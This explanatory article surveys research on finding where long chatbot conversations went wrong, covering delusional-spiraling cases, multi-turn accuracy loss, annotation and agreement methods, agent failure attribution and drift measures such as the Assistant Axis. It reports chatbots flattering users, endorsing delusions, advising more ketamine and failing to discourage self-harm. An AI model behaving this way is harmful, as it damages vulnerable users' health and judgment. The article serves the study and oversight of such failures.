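# How to find where a long conversation with an AI went wrong

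## What it means to say where a conversation went wrong

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Conversations with these models can run to thousands of messages, and in some of them the model reinforces a delusion, gives dangerous advice or helps someone act on a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases of "AI psychosis" or "delusional spiraling". The paper describes a man with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

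After such a case, the developer, the investigators and perhaps a court want to know where the conversation went wrong. Their evidence is the transcript, which records the conversation as a sequence of turns. A turn is one message, written either by the person (a user turn) or by the model (an assistant turn). Transcripts can be very long. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of nineteen people who had exchanged 390,447 messages with chatbots, about 20,000 each. Length is only part of the difficulty, because "where did it go wrong" has at least four meanings, which can point to four different turns.

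### How earlier turns enter later replies

Each time a language model replies, the chat software gives it the record so far: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), any stored notes from earlier conversations, any results from tools, the user's messages and the model's own replies. From this text, the model produces a new reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each token partly by chance. The software then adds the reply to the record. If the record becomes too long for the model to take in, the software drops or summarises the oldest part. A turn's prefix is everything before it in the transcript.

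An early error becomes part of the input for every later reply. If the model has called a weak idea brilliant, it bases all its later replies on a conversation that includes that judgment.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by rewriting a model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The model's task was to repeatedly look up the number that belongs to a word and add it to a running total. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level because the text was longer. Accuracy fell further with more planted errors. Larger models were no less affected by the planted errors, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, were largely unaffected.

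That escape may not carry over to harmful conversations, where there is no sum to redo. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 stretches of real chat from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. A model receives the record up to a chosen user turn and writes one reply, which a judge (a language model that reads and labels transcripts) then scores. When the record included 350 more of the earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Those extra messages came from both the user and the chatbot, so the increase reflects the history as a whole and not the chatbot's replies alone. Extra reasoning gave no clear protection, as its effect on delusional replies from GPT-5.4 was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

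Chance also matters, because the same beginning could have led to many different conversations. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies in this collection, yet when Moore and colleagues had it answer the same prefixes again, it scored 50.3% on delusional behaviour, against 86.2% for the recorded replies. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers chose these stretches because they were harmful. Part may also come from system prompts and stored memory that the original chats had and the replay lacked.

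### The lost-in-conversation experiment

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues reported in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025) that models do much worse on a task when they receive it piece by piece. The researchers took instructions with a checkable result and split them into "shards". In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

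The experiment covered 600 instructions in six kinds of task (Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school mathematics, table captions and document summaries) and 15 models. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Scores averaged about 90% when the whole instruction came in one message and 65% when it came in shards over several messages. The relative loss, averaged over tasks and models, was 39%. Rewording did not explain the loss, because models kept 95.1% of the original score when the same shards came in a single bulleted message. Harsh scoring did not explain it either. In the version published in 2026, Laban and colleagues explain that a sharded conversation received the score of its best attempt, while the one-message version allowed only one attempt.

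The largest change was in consistency. A model's score in its best runs fell by only about 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to roughly 50 points on the same instruction. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation unfolded, so it makes sense to look for the turn that decided the outcome. Setting the randomness to its minimum did not help much, because a one-token difference in an early turn can lead to a different conversation.

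Laban and colleagues also found that, in the code and mathematics tasks, the model's average score was 30.9 when it offered its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores. A second test comes closer to showing that earlier answers cause harm. At the end of a sharded conversation, the simulated user restated every requirement in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, up from 59.1%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. The model had all the information in both cases, but in the sharded conversation it could also see its own earlier attempts.

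The effect has shrunk since the 2025 tests but has not disappeared. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. A later replay study by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, still found a gap in all five models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that performance also drops when users change their request midway, by up to roughly 30% in relative terms and by more on some software engineering tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75 to 100% of the gap, though it somewhat reduced the smallest model's one-message performance.

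All of these results come from tasks with a checkable answer, most of them with simulated users. They show that the outcome of a conversation can depend on an early reply, but not how often this happens in delusional conversations.

### Four meanings of "where"

Suppose a user presents their own theory about numbers to a chatbot, which gives six replies, A1 to A6. A1 explains the mathematics, A2 praises the idea, and A3 calls it revolutionary. A4 tells the user that they are not deluded, A5 urges them to warn the authorities, and A6 drafts the letter. The outcome to be explained is that the letter exists. This outcome is either present or absent, but in other cases it may be a score from 0 to 1.

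The onset turn is the first turn at which a reader can see the problem. Here it is A2, where the assistant shifts from explaining to praising. This doesn't mean that A2 caused what followed, since the letter might have come even if A2 had been measured. The onset also depends on the reader, and a more lenient one would place it at A3.

The pivotal turn is the turn whose actual content raised the chance of the outcome most, measured as the chance just after the turn minus the chance just before it. In the example, where the outcome is the letter, the pivotal turn is A3. A warning to the authorities is a natural continuation once the record contains the word "revolutionary", but it wasn't when the record contained only a compliment. Even the largest increase may be small, and other turns may have raised the chance almost as much.

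The point of commitment is the last turn at which drawing a new reply from the same model would still often have avoided the outcome. To find it by resampling, the tester keeps the conversation before a given turn fixed, draws many new replies, lets the conversation continue from each, and counts how often the letter appears. In the example, the point of commitment is A4, because a new reply there would still often have led away from the letter, but one turn later it seldom would have. The tester has to choose a threshold for "often" and report it.

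A repair point is a turn where a deliberately better reply would have avoided the outcome. A person or another model may write that reply, even if the original model was unlikely to. A5 can therefore be a repair point after the point of commitment has passed. The better reply there could have been a plain statement that the theory does not hold and there is nothing to report. A conversation may have several repair points, and A5 is the last one here. A6 does not count, because replacing the letter removes the outcome by definition.

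The four labels thus fall on A2, A3, A4 and A5, and later sections explain why, using the chance of the letter at each turn. Real transcripts may be less orderly, and the onset may come long after the turn that did the damage. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent, a model that carries out a long task with tools, whose wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50. The paper also asks at what point a failure "became inevitable". This is close to the point of commitment, but "inevitable" is too strong for the example, because a good enough reply after A4 could still have prevented the letter, even though it was likely by then.

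### Defining the outcome first

None of this works until someone has specified the outcome. If the complaint about the example were that the model called a worthless theory revolutionary, A3 would be the outcome itself, and only what came before could explain it. If it were that the user posted the letter, the transcript might not show whether that happened, and resampling couldn't establish it.

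When an AI fails a task, the task itself usually defines what counts as wrong. Laban and colleagues could run the Python function against its tests and compare the answer about the snowballs with the right number. But two of their six tasks needed a graded score rather than a pass or fail, and a language model graded the summaries. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the general difficulty of deciding whether observed behaviour is correct. Huo and colleagues consider it especially acute for agents, because the same request can have several equally acceptable results.

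Harmful conversations are harder still, because they have no final answer to mark and the transcript holds only the written part of what happens in a person's life. Researchers therefore score the messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) lists types of message that are expected to accompany psychological harm, but it does not measure the harm itself. Moore and colleagues use 16 such types for chatbot replies. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for each type, and each type has its own cutoff. The judge and human annotators agreed in 77.9% of cases, with a kappa of .566 (kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Moving a cutoff changes whether some replies count as harmful, which may also change the onset turn. Some of the types are omissions, such as "did not discourage self-harm", and a missing sentence has no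 obvious location in the transcript.

People do not find the labelling easy either. Mehta and colleagues counted a message as endorsing a delusion if it showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and hypotheticals. These labels describe only the content of a message, so they don't establish what anyone believed. Using this definition, three human raters reached moderate agreement, with a kappa of .60 on chatbot messages and .53 on user messages.

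An investigator therefore has to choose how broadly to define the outcome. A narrow outcome, such as the letter, is easy to verify but may miss what matters about the case. Two careful readers may disagree on whether a broader one, such as "the model reinforced a delusion", happened, even though it is closer to the harm.

### Gradual drift and sudden switches

Looking for the one turn where a conversation went wrong assumes that one turn stands out. In a sudden switch, one does, because the chance of the outcome jumps at a single message and barely changes elsewhere. Drift is a change in the model's behaviour over a conversation, away from how it behaves, or should behave, at the start. When drift is gradual, the chance rises in small steps, and the pivotal turn may raise it so little more than nearby turns do that naming it alone would mislead. The invented example falls between a sudden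 switch and gradual drift. Each reply from A2 on goes a little further than the last, and the biggest step is at A3.

There is evidence of both in real harmful conversations. Mehta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their logs to estimate how much one delusional message raises the odds of the next. A delusional message from the user strongly raised the odds of one from the chatbot, but this effect halved within about half a chatbot turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a weaker initial effect on its later ones, but that effect took about 2.5 chatbot turns to halve, so the effects of successive messages accumulated. Over the whole logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences they estimated. These estimates are based on the order of events, not an experiment, so an unrecorded cause could produce the same pattern.

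In the replays by Moore and colleagues, 100 more messages of history raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after they allowed for how much of that behaviour the earlier assistant turns already contained. They found no clear effect on sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* gives a theoretical account of how a person could drift gradually. Constant agreement strengthens a small suspicion, and the stronger suspicion draws further agreement, until it becomes a firm belief without any single message having to be outrageous.

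Averages over many conversations are a poor guide to whether any one of them drifted gradually or broke at a single step. In the simplest case, given by Sinha and colleagues, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the task. The share of runs still intact after *t* steps is then *p* to the power *t*. With *p* at 0.99, half the runs have failed by step 69. The curve slopes down smoothly, even though each failed run broke at one particular step. Something similar happens in real coding conversations. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), between 40 and 73% of tasks, depending on the model, lost behaviour that had worked earlier in an eight-turn conversation, and later turns rarely restored it. The losses clustered on requests for error handling and for more general inputs. Somebody who saw only the falling average would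 diagnose drift, but many of the individual transcripts may contain a specific request after which the code stopped working.

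## Human annotation of long transcripts

A falling average doesn't show where a particular conversation went wrong, so someone has to read the transcripts. Researchers also use human labels to evaluate most other methods. When they report that a language model identified the right turn, they usually mean that it chose the turn a human annotator had marked. How far to trust that label depends on what the annotators were asked to mark, how much of the conversation they saw, and how they handled disagreements.

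### Choosing the unit

The smallest unit that annotators commonly label is a single message. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, labelled each message, so every label has an exact place in the transcript. An exchange, meaning a user turn and the reply to it, is a good unit for judging whether the reply was appropriate. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians rated 375 exchanges between chatbots and simulated users on a scale from safe to clearly harmful. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians each rated 90 whole simulated conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was good (.77), but a rating of a whole conversation does not show where in it something went wrong.

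An episode links an error to its consequences, however far apart they are. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced episodes through failed runs of AI agents, from the step where a fault entered to the step where the failure became visible. In 88 of these runs, the median distance between those steps was 67% of the run's length. A language model (Claude) labelled the runs using a written protocol, and the team has not yet measured how well people would agree with its labels.

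Episodes in harmful chats can also continue across conversations. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several new conversations. An annotator who read only one of those new conversations would not find where the message came from.

### Whose conversations they were

The study's 391,562 messages come from 19 people and 4,761 conversations. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers advertised a survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project shared more logs with the owners' consent, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers excluded eight logs that were not in English, files they could not easily parse, and logs that showed no sign of delusions.

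This sample can show what happens in severe cases, but not how common they are. It has no comparison group of people who chatted just as much and came to no harm, so it cannot show which kinds of message distinguish harmful conversations. It also leaves out anyone unwilling or unable to report. Three participants' chats contained 57% of the messages. Because 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the totals are weak evidence about newer models.

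The transcripts also have gaps. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches whenever the user edits a message or asks for a new reply. The researchers kept one branch per conversation, so a user may have been influenced by a reply that the annotators never saw.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook is a set of written definitions and examples that annotators use to decide when a label, or code, applies. Five team members read samples from all the logs, and the only three complete logs they had at the time, and noted recurring themes. They also drew on clinical rating scales for psychosis and advice from a psychiatrist on the team. They reduced their first list of 53 codes to 28.

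Each definition states what to include and exclude, with up to 12 examples of messages that fit or narrowly fail to fit. For instance, the code for "grand significance" covers claims by the chatbot that the user or their ideas have historical, cosmic or spiritual importance, but not ordinary compliments. In the invented conversation about a theory of numbers, the reply that calls the theory revolutionary (A3) would probably qualify, whereas the earlier praise (A2) would count only as "positive affirmation". The onset therefore depends on which of these codes an investigator treats as the problem.

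Some exclusions are hard to apply. The codes for delusional thinking exclude fiction, but one participant began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Annotators can't apply a rule to find the exact point in that log where the fiction stopped.

The team tested its definitions by labelling messages by hand and having a language model label the same ones, then revised the codebook where the labels differed. After three rounds, the wording probably suited the model and the people who wrote it, so an outsider using it might agree with them less than they agreed with each other.

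### What a short window hides

People could not label 391,562 messages by hand, so the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash. The model saw each message along with the three before it, as did the human annotators who checked its labels. A reply such as "yes, exactly" is hard to interpret without the message it answers, and the three previous messages are usually enough to make its meaning clear.

A window of four messages is not enough to show slow change. Suppose a chatbot's praise becomes slightly warmer every 50 messages. An annotator who sees only four messages at a time has no earlier, cooler reply to compare them with. The annotator also can't see a warning that the chatbot gave 200 messages ago and has since abandoned. Researchers can still plot how often a label occurs over time, as Mehta and colleagues did in effect when they fitted their statistical model to labels made with the same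 window. But such a plot shows a change only when messages cross the threshold for a label. If praise grows warmer but never enough to be labeled "grand significance", the count for that label stays the same.

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that assessments of mental health risk should cover the whole dialogue, because the risk often builds without a single tipping point. Their article is a viewpoint based on published cases and earlier research, and it doesn't test annotation methods. They also argue that even a full transcript would not reveal a person's state of mind, and that some harms, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from other people, may occur even when nothing in the text is overtly unsafe.

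Reading a long transcript in full is slow. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed about 31 minutes to annotate each agent run, with runs averaging 33 steps. At a minute per message, a log of 20,000 messages would take one person more than 300 hours. A faster option is to show annotators an early stretch and a late stretch side by side and ask what has changed.

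### Measuring agreement

Annotators should label independently before they discuss anything, because their agreement is a test of the definitions only if they haven't conferred. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items they label the same way. This share is misleadingly high for rare labels, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time regardless of what they read.

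Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 messages as delusional, and 5 of these are the same messages. Both say "yes" to 5 messages and "no" to 85, so they agree on 90%. If each had marked 10% at random, they would have agreed on "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and on "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which means the raters achieved less than half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa is for three or more, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ratings on a scale.

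*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* checked the model's labels against human judgments of 560 messages. The sample included 10 messages the model had marked and 10 random messages for each of the 28 codes. Three annotators from a pool of seven judged each message without seeing the model's answer, and their Fleiss' kappa was .613. The model's figures given earlier, 77.9% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of .566, compare its labels with the human majority on these messages.

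Most of the model's errors were false alarms. It missed 8 of the 191 messages that the human majority labeled with the code, but the majority rejected 116 of the model's 299 labels. The figures also depend on how the researchers drew the sample. On the random half alone, where few messages fit the label, accuracy rose to 87.1% while kappa fell to .448. A kappa from one sample therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another where the label is rarer.

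The average hides large differences between codes:

| Code | Messages on which all three people agreed | Kappa among people | Kappa, model and human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot discourages self-harm | 95% | .93 | .70 |
| User expresses suicidal thoughts | 90% | .86 | .80 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 70% | .60 | .49 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 60% | .17 | .24 |
| Chatbot explains away counterevidence | 80% | −.07 | undefined |

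These figures are rough because each code was checked on only 20 messages, but the annotators agreed far more on explicit statements about self-harm than on whether praise had become grandiose. The model applied the grand-significance label to 37.5% of all chatbot messages, but the human majority rejected 9 of the 13 such labels in the check, so the true share may be much lower. In the last row, agreement is 80% but kappa is below zero because few annotators used the label, and those who did chose different messages.

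Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for the two most sensitive user codes. They upheld 69 of 81 labels for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. Their review removes false alarms but cannot recover messages that the model missed, such as a euphemism for suicide. The researchers recommend their tool only for broad statistics, such as their own analysis of which messages tend to follow which, or as a filter before human annotation. An investigator who wants to trace a problem to a particular turn can use the tool only as a filter and has to read the flagged messages.

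### Choosing one decisive step

Labelling messages does not settle which of them mattered. Most work on that question has studied AI agents that failed tasks with checkable answers. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used collection of 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. The paper defines an error as decisive if correcting it, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit, would have made the run succeed. If there are several such errors, the earliest counts, so the decisive step is the earliest repair point and not necessarily the pivotal turn.

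The annotators did not rerun anything, so they had to imagine the correction. Their guideline also differed slightly from the definition. They were supposed to pick the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's earliest mistake. If another agent had made a less obvious but equally decisive error earlier, annotators following the guideline would skip it.

Three experts divided the runs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15 to 30% of their labels. They discussed the unsure cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. These three steps took 84 hours in all. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the initial disagreement was about 20% on average. There is no kappa for the whole collection because only one expert labelled each run at first.

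Later projects had several people label the same runs before any discussion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of .72 for the responsible agent but .64 for the step. In *TrajAudit* (2026), Wang, Xie and Huo report a kappa of .78 on the earliest decisive step in coding tasks. They had first reduced 500 candidate runs to 102, partly by keeping only those with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests may have several causes. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached .91 on one set of tasks, but models had proposed labels beforehand, which can pull annotators towards the same answer. The researchers tried to quantify this risk.

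Discussion can raise agreement between annotators by clearing up real misunderstandings, but also by making people give in. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), agreement between the two annotators rose substantially after they discussed their definitions, reaching 88.2% on one task. Consensus labels are unanimous by definition, so readers need the agreement figure from before the discussion to judge how hard the question was.

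### Why two answers can both be valid

When Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs, they considered the labels of 14 uncertain, and models that tried to name the faulty step did worse on those. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In another kind of case, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem, so either the instruction or the click could be called the failure. In seven runs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

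For a study by In and colleagues, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure of each of 289 runs. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in strictness. But the experts also had to write down what the agent should have done, and they could disagree about what a good strategy was. An expert who expects the agents to search the web first will see an error where they start writing code, while one who accepts starting with code will see the first error later. In and colleagues keep these differences and rank the steps by how many experts marked them.

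Annotators may also be answering different questions. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared the step where a fault entered with the step labelled decisive in Who&When. The two were the same in 40 of 88 runs. The fault entered earlier in 37, usually because the decisive step acted on a wrong assumption already in a plan. It entered later in 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the error at the labelled step and a different error caused the failure. When the wrong assumption was in a plan, a developer could correct either the plan or the action that followed from it.

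Wang, Xie and Huo tested the labels on 30 of their labelled runs by writing a corrected version of the faulty step and letting the agent continue from there. All 30 runs then succeeded, so each label identified a step where the run could be repaired. Correcting a different step might also have worked, so these labels may not be the only correct ones.

The same ambiguity exists in harmful conversations, which have no such test suite. In the invented conversation, one reader may choose A2, because a measured reply there would have set a different tone, and another may choose A5, the last repair point. Both can be right, and they disagree only if the protocol told them to mark the earliest repair point or the pivotal turn.

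### When the annotator knows the ending

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. An annotator who knows that the invented conversation ends with a letter to the authorities may find the first compliment ominous, although the same compliment would seem harmless in a conversation that ended well.

The annotators of Who&When knew that every run had failed, and their guideline still required them to choose an agent to blame if they saw no obvious mistake. This made it almost certain that they would blame some agent, which may help explain why reviewers later found labelled steps without a clear error. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) went further and used an assessment of the final result to guide their search for contributing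 steps. This makes sense for debugging, where knowing the right answer helps to find the error, but it is a poor way to establish what a developer or a safety monitor could have noticed at the time.

The usual remedy is blinding, which means withholding information that could sway the annotator, but its effect depends on what is withheld. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a second annotator worked without seeing earlier labels or model outputs, on a set that included 50 steps with no failure. This prevents copying, but it doesn't hide how a run ended. The short window in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* did hide what came next, but it also hid slow change. The annotators were also the study's authors, and they still knew that every participant had reported harm.

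An investigator can reveal the transcript one turn at a time, keeping earlier turns visible, and have annotators record a judgment before they see the next turn. The set should include long conversations that ended well, and the annotators should not know which ones those are. How often they report a problem in those conversations shows how readily they find fault. Afterwards they can read the whole transcript and label it again, and any shift in their labels towards earlier turns gives an estimate of hindsight bias. Cases that have been in the news are difficult to blind, and several of the 19 participants had shared their chats with journalists.

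### Marking the onset turn

Reading forward works especially well for finding the onset turn, because the onset depends on what a reader can see at the time. Researchers have to fix the criterion in advance. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) used a fixed criterion for a desirable event. Its raters marked the first interaction in which the model advised the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. The study also distinguishes any recommendation of professional help from explicit advice to limit or stop using chatbots. The first occurrence may fall at a different point under each definition, and the location of the first harmful reply may likewise depend on how harm is defined.

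The first message that a model flags is not a reliable sign of where the problem began. In the random half of the check described above, the model applied a code to 11.8% of the messages that should not have received it. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 20 harmless messages would be 92%, so the apparent onset would nearly always come too early. A person should confirm the first flagged message, or the rule should require several flagged messages close together.

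Ordinary kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on an onset, because it treats a disagreement between turns 50 and 51 the same as one between turns 50 and 900. The distance between the annotators' answers is more informative. If careful readers remain split between A2 and A3, the record should give both turns and the criterion behind each.

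## Measuring drift turn by turn

A drift measure can reveal slow change that annotators miss. It scores every assistant turn in the same way, and the scores form a curve. Suppose a judge rates how strongly each reply in the invented conversation endorses the user's theory, from 0 to 10, and gives A1 to A6 the scores 1, 3, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The curve clearly rises, but the investigator still has to work out where it rises most and whether the rise is more than noise.

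The number can come from three places:

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out for each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Label or text score | The text of the turn, often with some context | A yes or no, a rating, or a position among other texts |
| Divergence | Next-token probabilities from the model and from a reference model | The difference between the two, which is zero if they agree |
| Projection | The model's internal activations | A position along a chosen direction |

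The first measure requires only the transcript, but the other two require access to a model's probabilities or internals, which companies rarely give for their best-known chatbots.

### Scores from the text

Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, labelled drift in conversations between 80 older adults and a voice assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Each session had a protocol. The one for a mental health check-in, for instance, allowed questions about mood but no advice on coping. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked an assistant turn as drift if it departed from the protocol. It marked 455 of 4,338 turns, about one in ten. These formed 214 episodes (unbroken runs of marked turns), which averaged about two turns each and occurred in 160 of the 449 sessions.

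The researchers then divided each session into tenths. In five of the six kinds of session, drift was less frequent early on and often peaked in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3% of assistant turns in the first tenth to 38% between 60 and 70% of the way through. The timing may reflect the order of the protocol as much as the length of the conversation. In the wellness sessions, planning came after reflection and may have given the assistant more chances to overstep.

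The drift labels are weak. In 12 sessions that people also checked, every turn the model marked as drift was correct, but it found only 15 of the 30 drifting turns that people counted. On another 36 sessions, human and model drift rates agreed poorly (an intraclass correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect). Viranda and colleagues therefore treat the drift results as exploratory, and they did not test the timing statistically. A labeller that misses half of all drift will often miss the first drifting turn, which makes the onset look later than it was. False alarms have the opposite effect. The conversations were also not harmful. The most common kind of drift was an action that the session did not allow.

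A text score can also measure drift without first defining it. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, then converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together. Replies from different models started in the same region, and each model's replies then moved towards a separate region. An embedding also moves when the subject changes, so Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding for each debate topic. In a real chat, the subject may change partway through, for example from number theory to the user's marriage, so a jump in the embedding may only reflect the new subject.

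Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) avoided this problem by asking the same questions throughout. They copied a long coding session at 12 positions, asked each copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and then discarded the copy, so the questions never affected the session itself. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. For 17 of 23 models, answers after the real session scored at least 0.30 points lower than answers after the filler. The gap was often present at the first position and did not grow steadily.

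The filler rules out length as the explanation. But shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real session did, so the shift can't be attributed to any particular event in the session. A model saying it likes Python is also very different from a model reinforcing a delusion.

### Divergence from a reference model

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Divergence compares these probabilities with those of a reference model that reads the same conversation. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

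D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) × log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

Here q_t(y) is the probability the tested model gives token y at turn t, p_t(y) is the reference model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose only two words could follow "Your theory is". The tested model gives "revolutionary" 0.6 and "unproven" 0.4, while the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75.

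The researchers compared smaller open models with GPT-4.1 as the reference. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier tone, a personal anecdote and other conflicting changes. In the other, the models played shop or airline customers with a fixed goal. Divergence fluctuated within a band in both tasks and did not grow steadily. In the customer simulations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12%.

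Dongre and colleagues interpret the band as an equilibrium. They fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low ones to rise, and the curve settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05 and the estimated level was 14.8. Random scatter around a fixed level, with no link between one turn and the next, would also give a slope of about −1, with an R² (the share of variance that the line explains) of about 0.5. The reported R² is 0.49. So the results support the claim that divergence did not grow over these few turns, but they are weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. Reminders did not always help; for this model, they raised the estimated level to 15.7.

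Using GPT-4.1 as the reference causes two further problems. Divergence from it measures how differently a model behaves, but not whether it behaves worse. Both models also read the same history, so if a long run of praise makes both more flattering, they can drift together while the divergence stays flat. This is a serious risk in harmful conversations, because longer histories did make replies worse in *DelusionEval*. Dongre and colleagues didn't test any harmful conversations.

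### The Assistant Axis

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers can measure how far a reply lies along that direction. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for the direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters.

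The researchers first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to jester to ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 replies, and a judge removed those in which the model had not taken on the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a point for each role, and did the same for the model's default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the default point minus the average of the role points. As a check, the researchers calculated the direction along which the roles differed most. It was similar to the axis in all three models, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other.

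To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations into one list, h. They then take the dot product of h and the axis, v, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the dot product falls from turn to turn, the model is moving away from its usual manner.

Three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three tested models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

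The user's latest message largely predicted the position of the reply. A regression on embeddings of these messages explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the models near the assistant end. Messages in which users disclosed distress, or pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe what it experiences, moved them away. A low point on the curve may therefore reflect what the user has just written rather than an effect that built up over many turns. But the earlier turns may have led the user to write that message.

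Distance from the usual manner is an imperfect sign of harm. In a separate test, models that had just taken on a role received a harmful request. They complied more often the further they were from the assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from that end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

To find out whether the direction affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far along it, a method they call activation capping:

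h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

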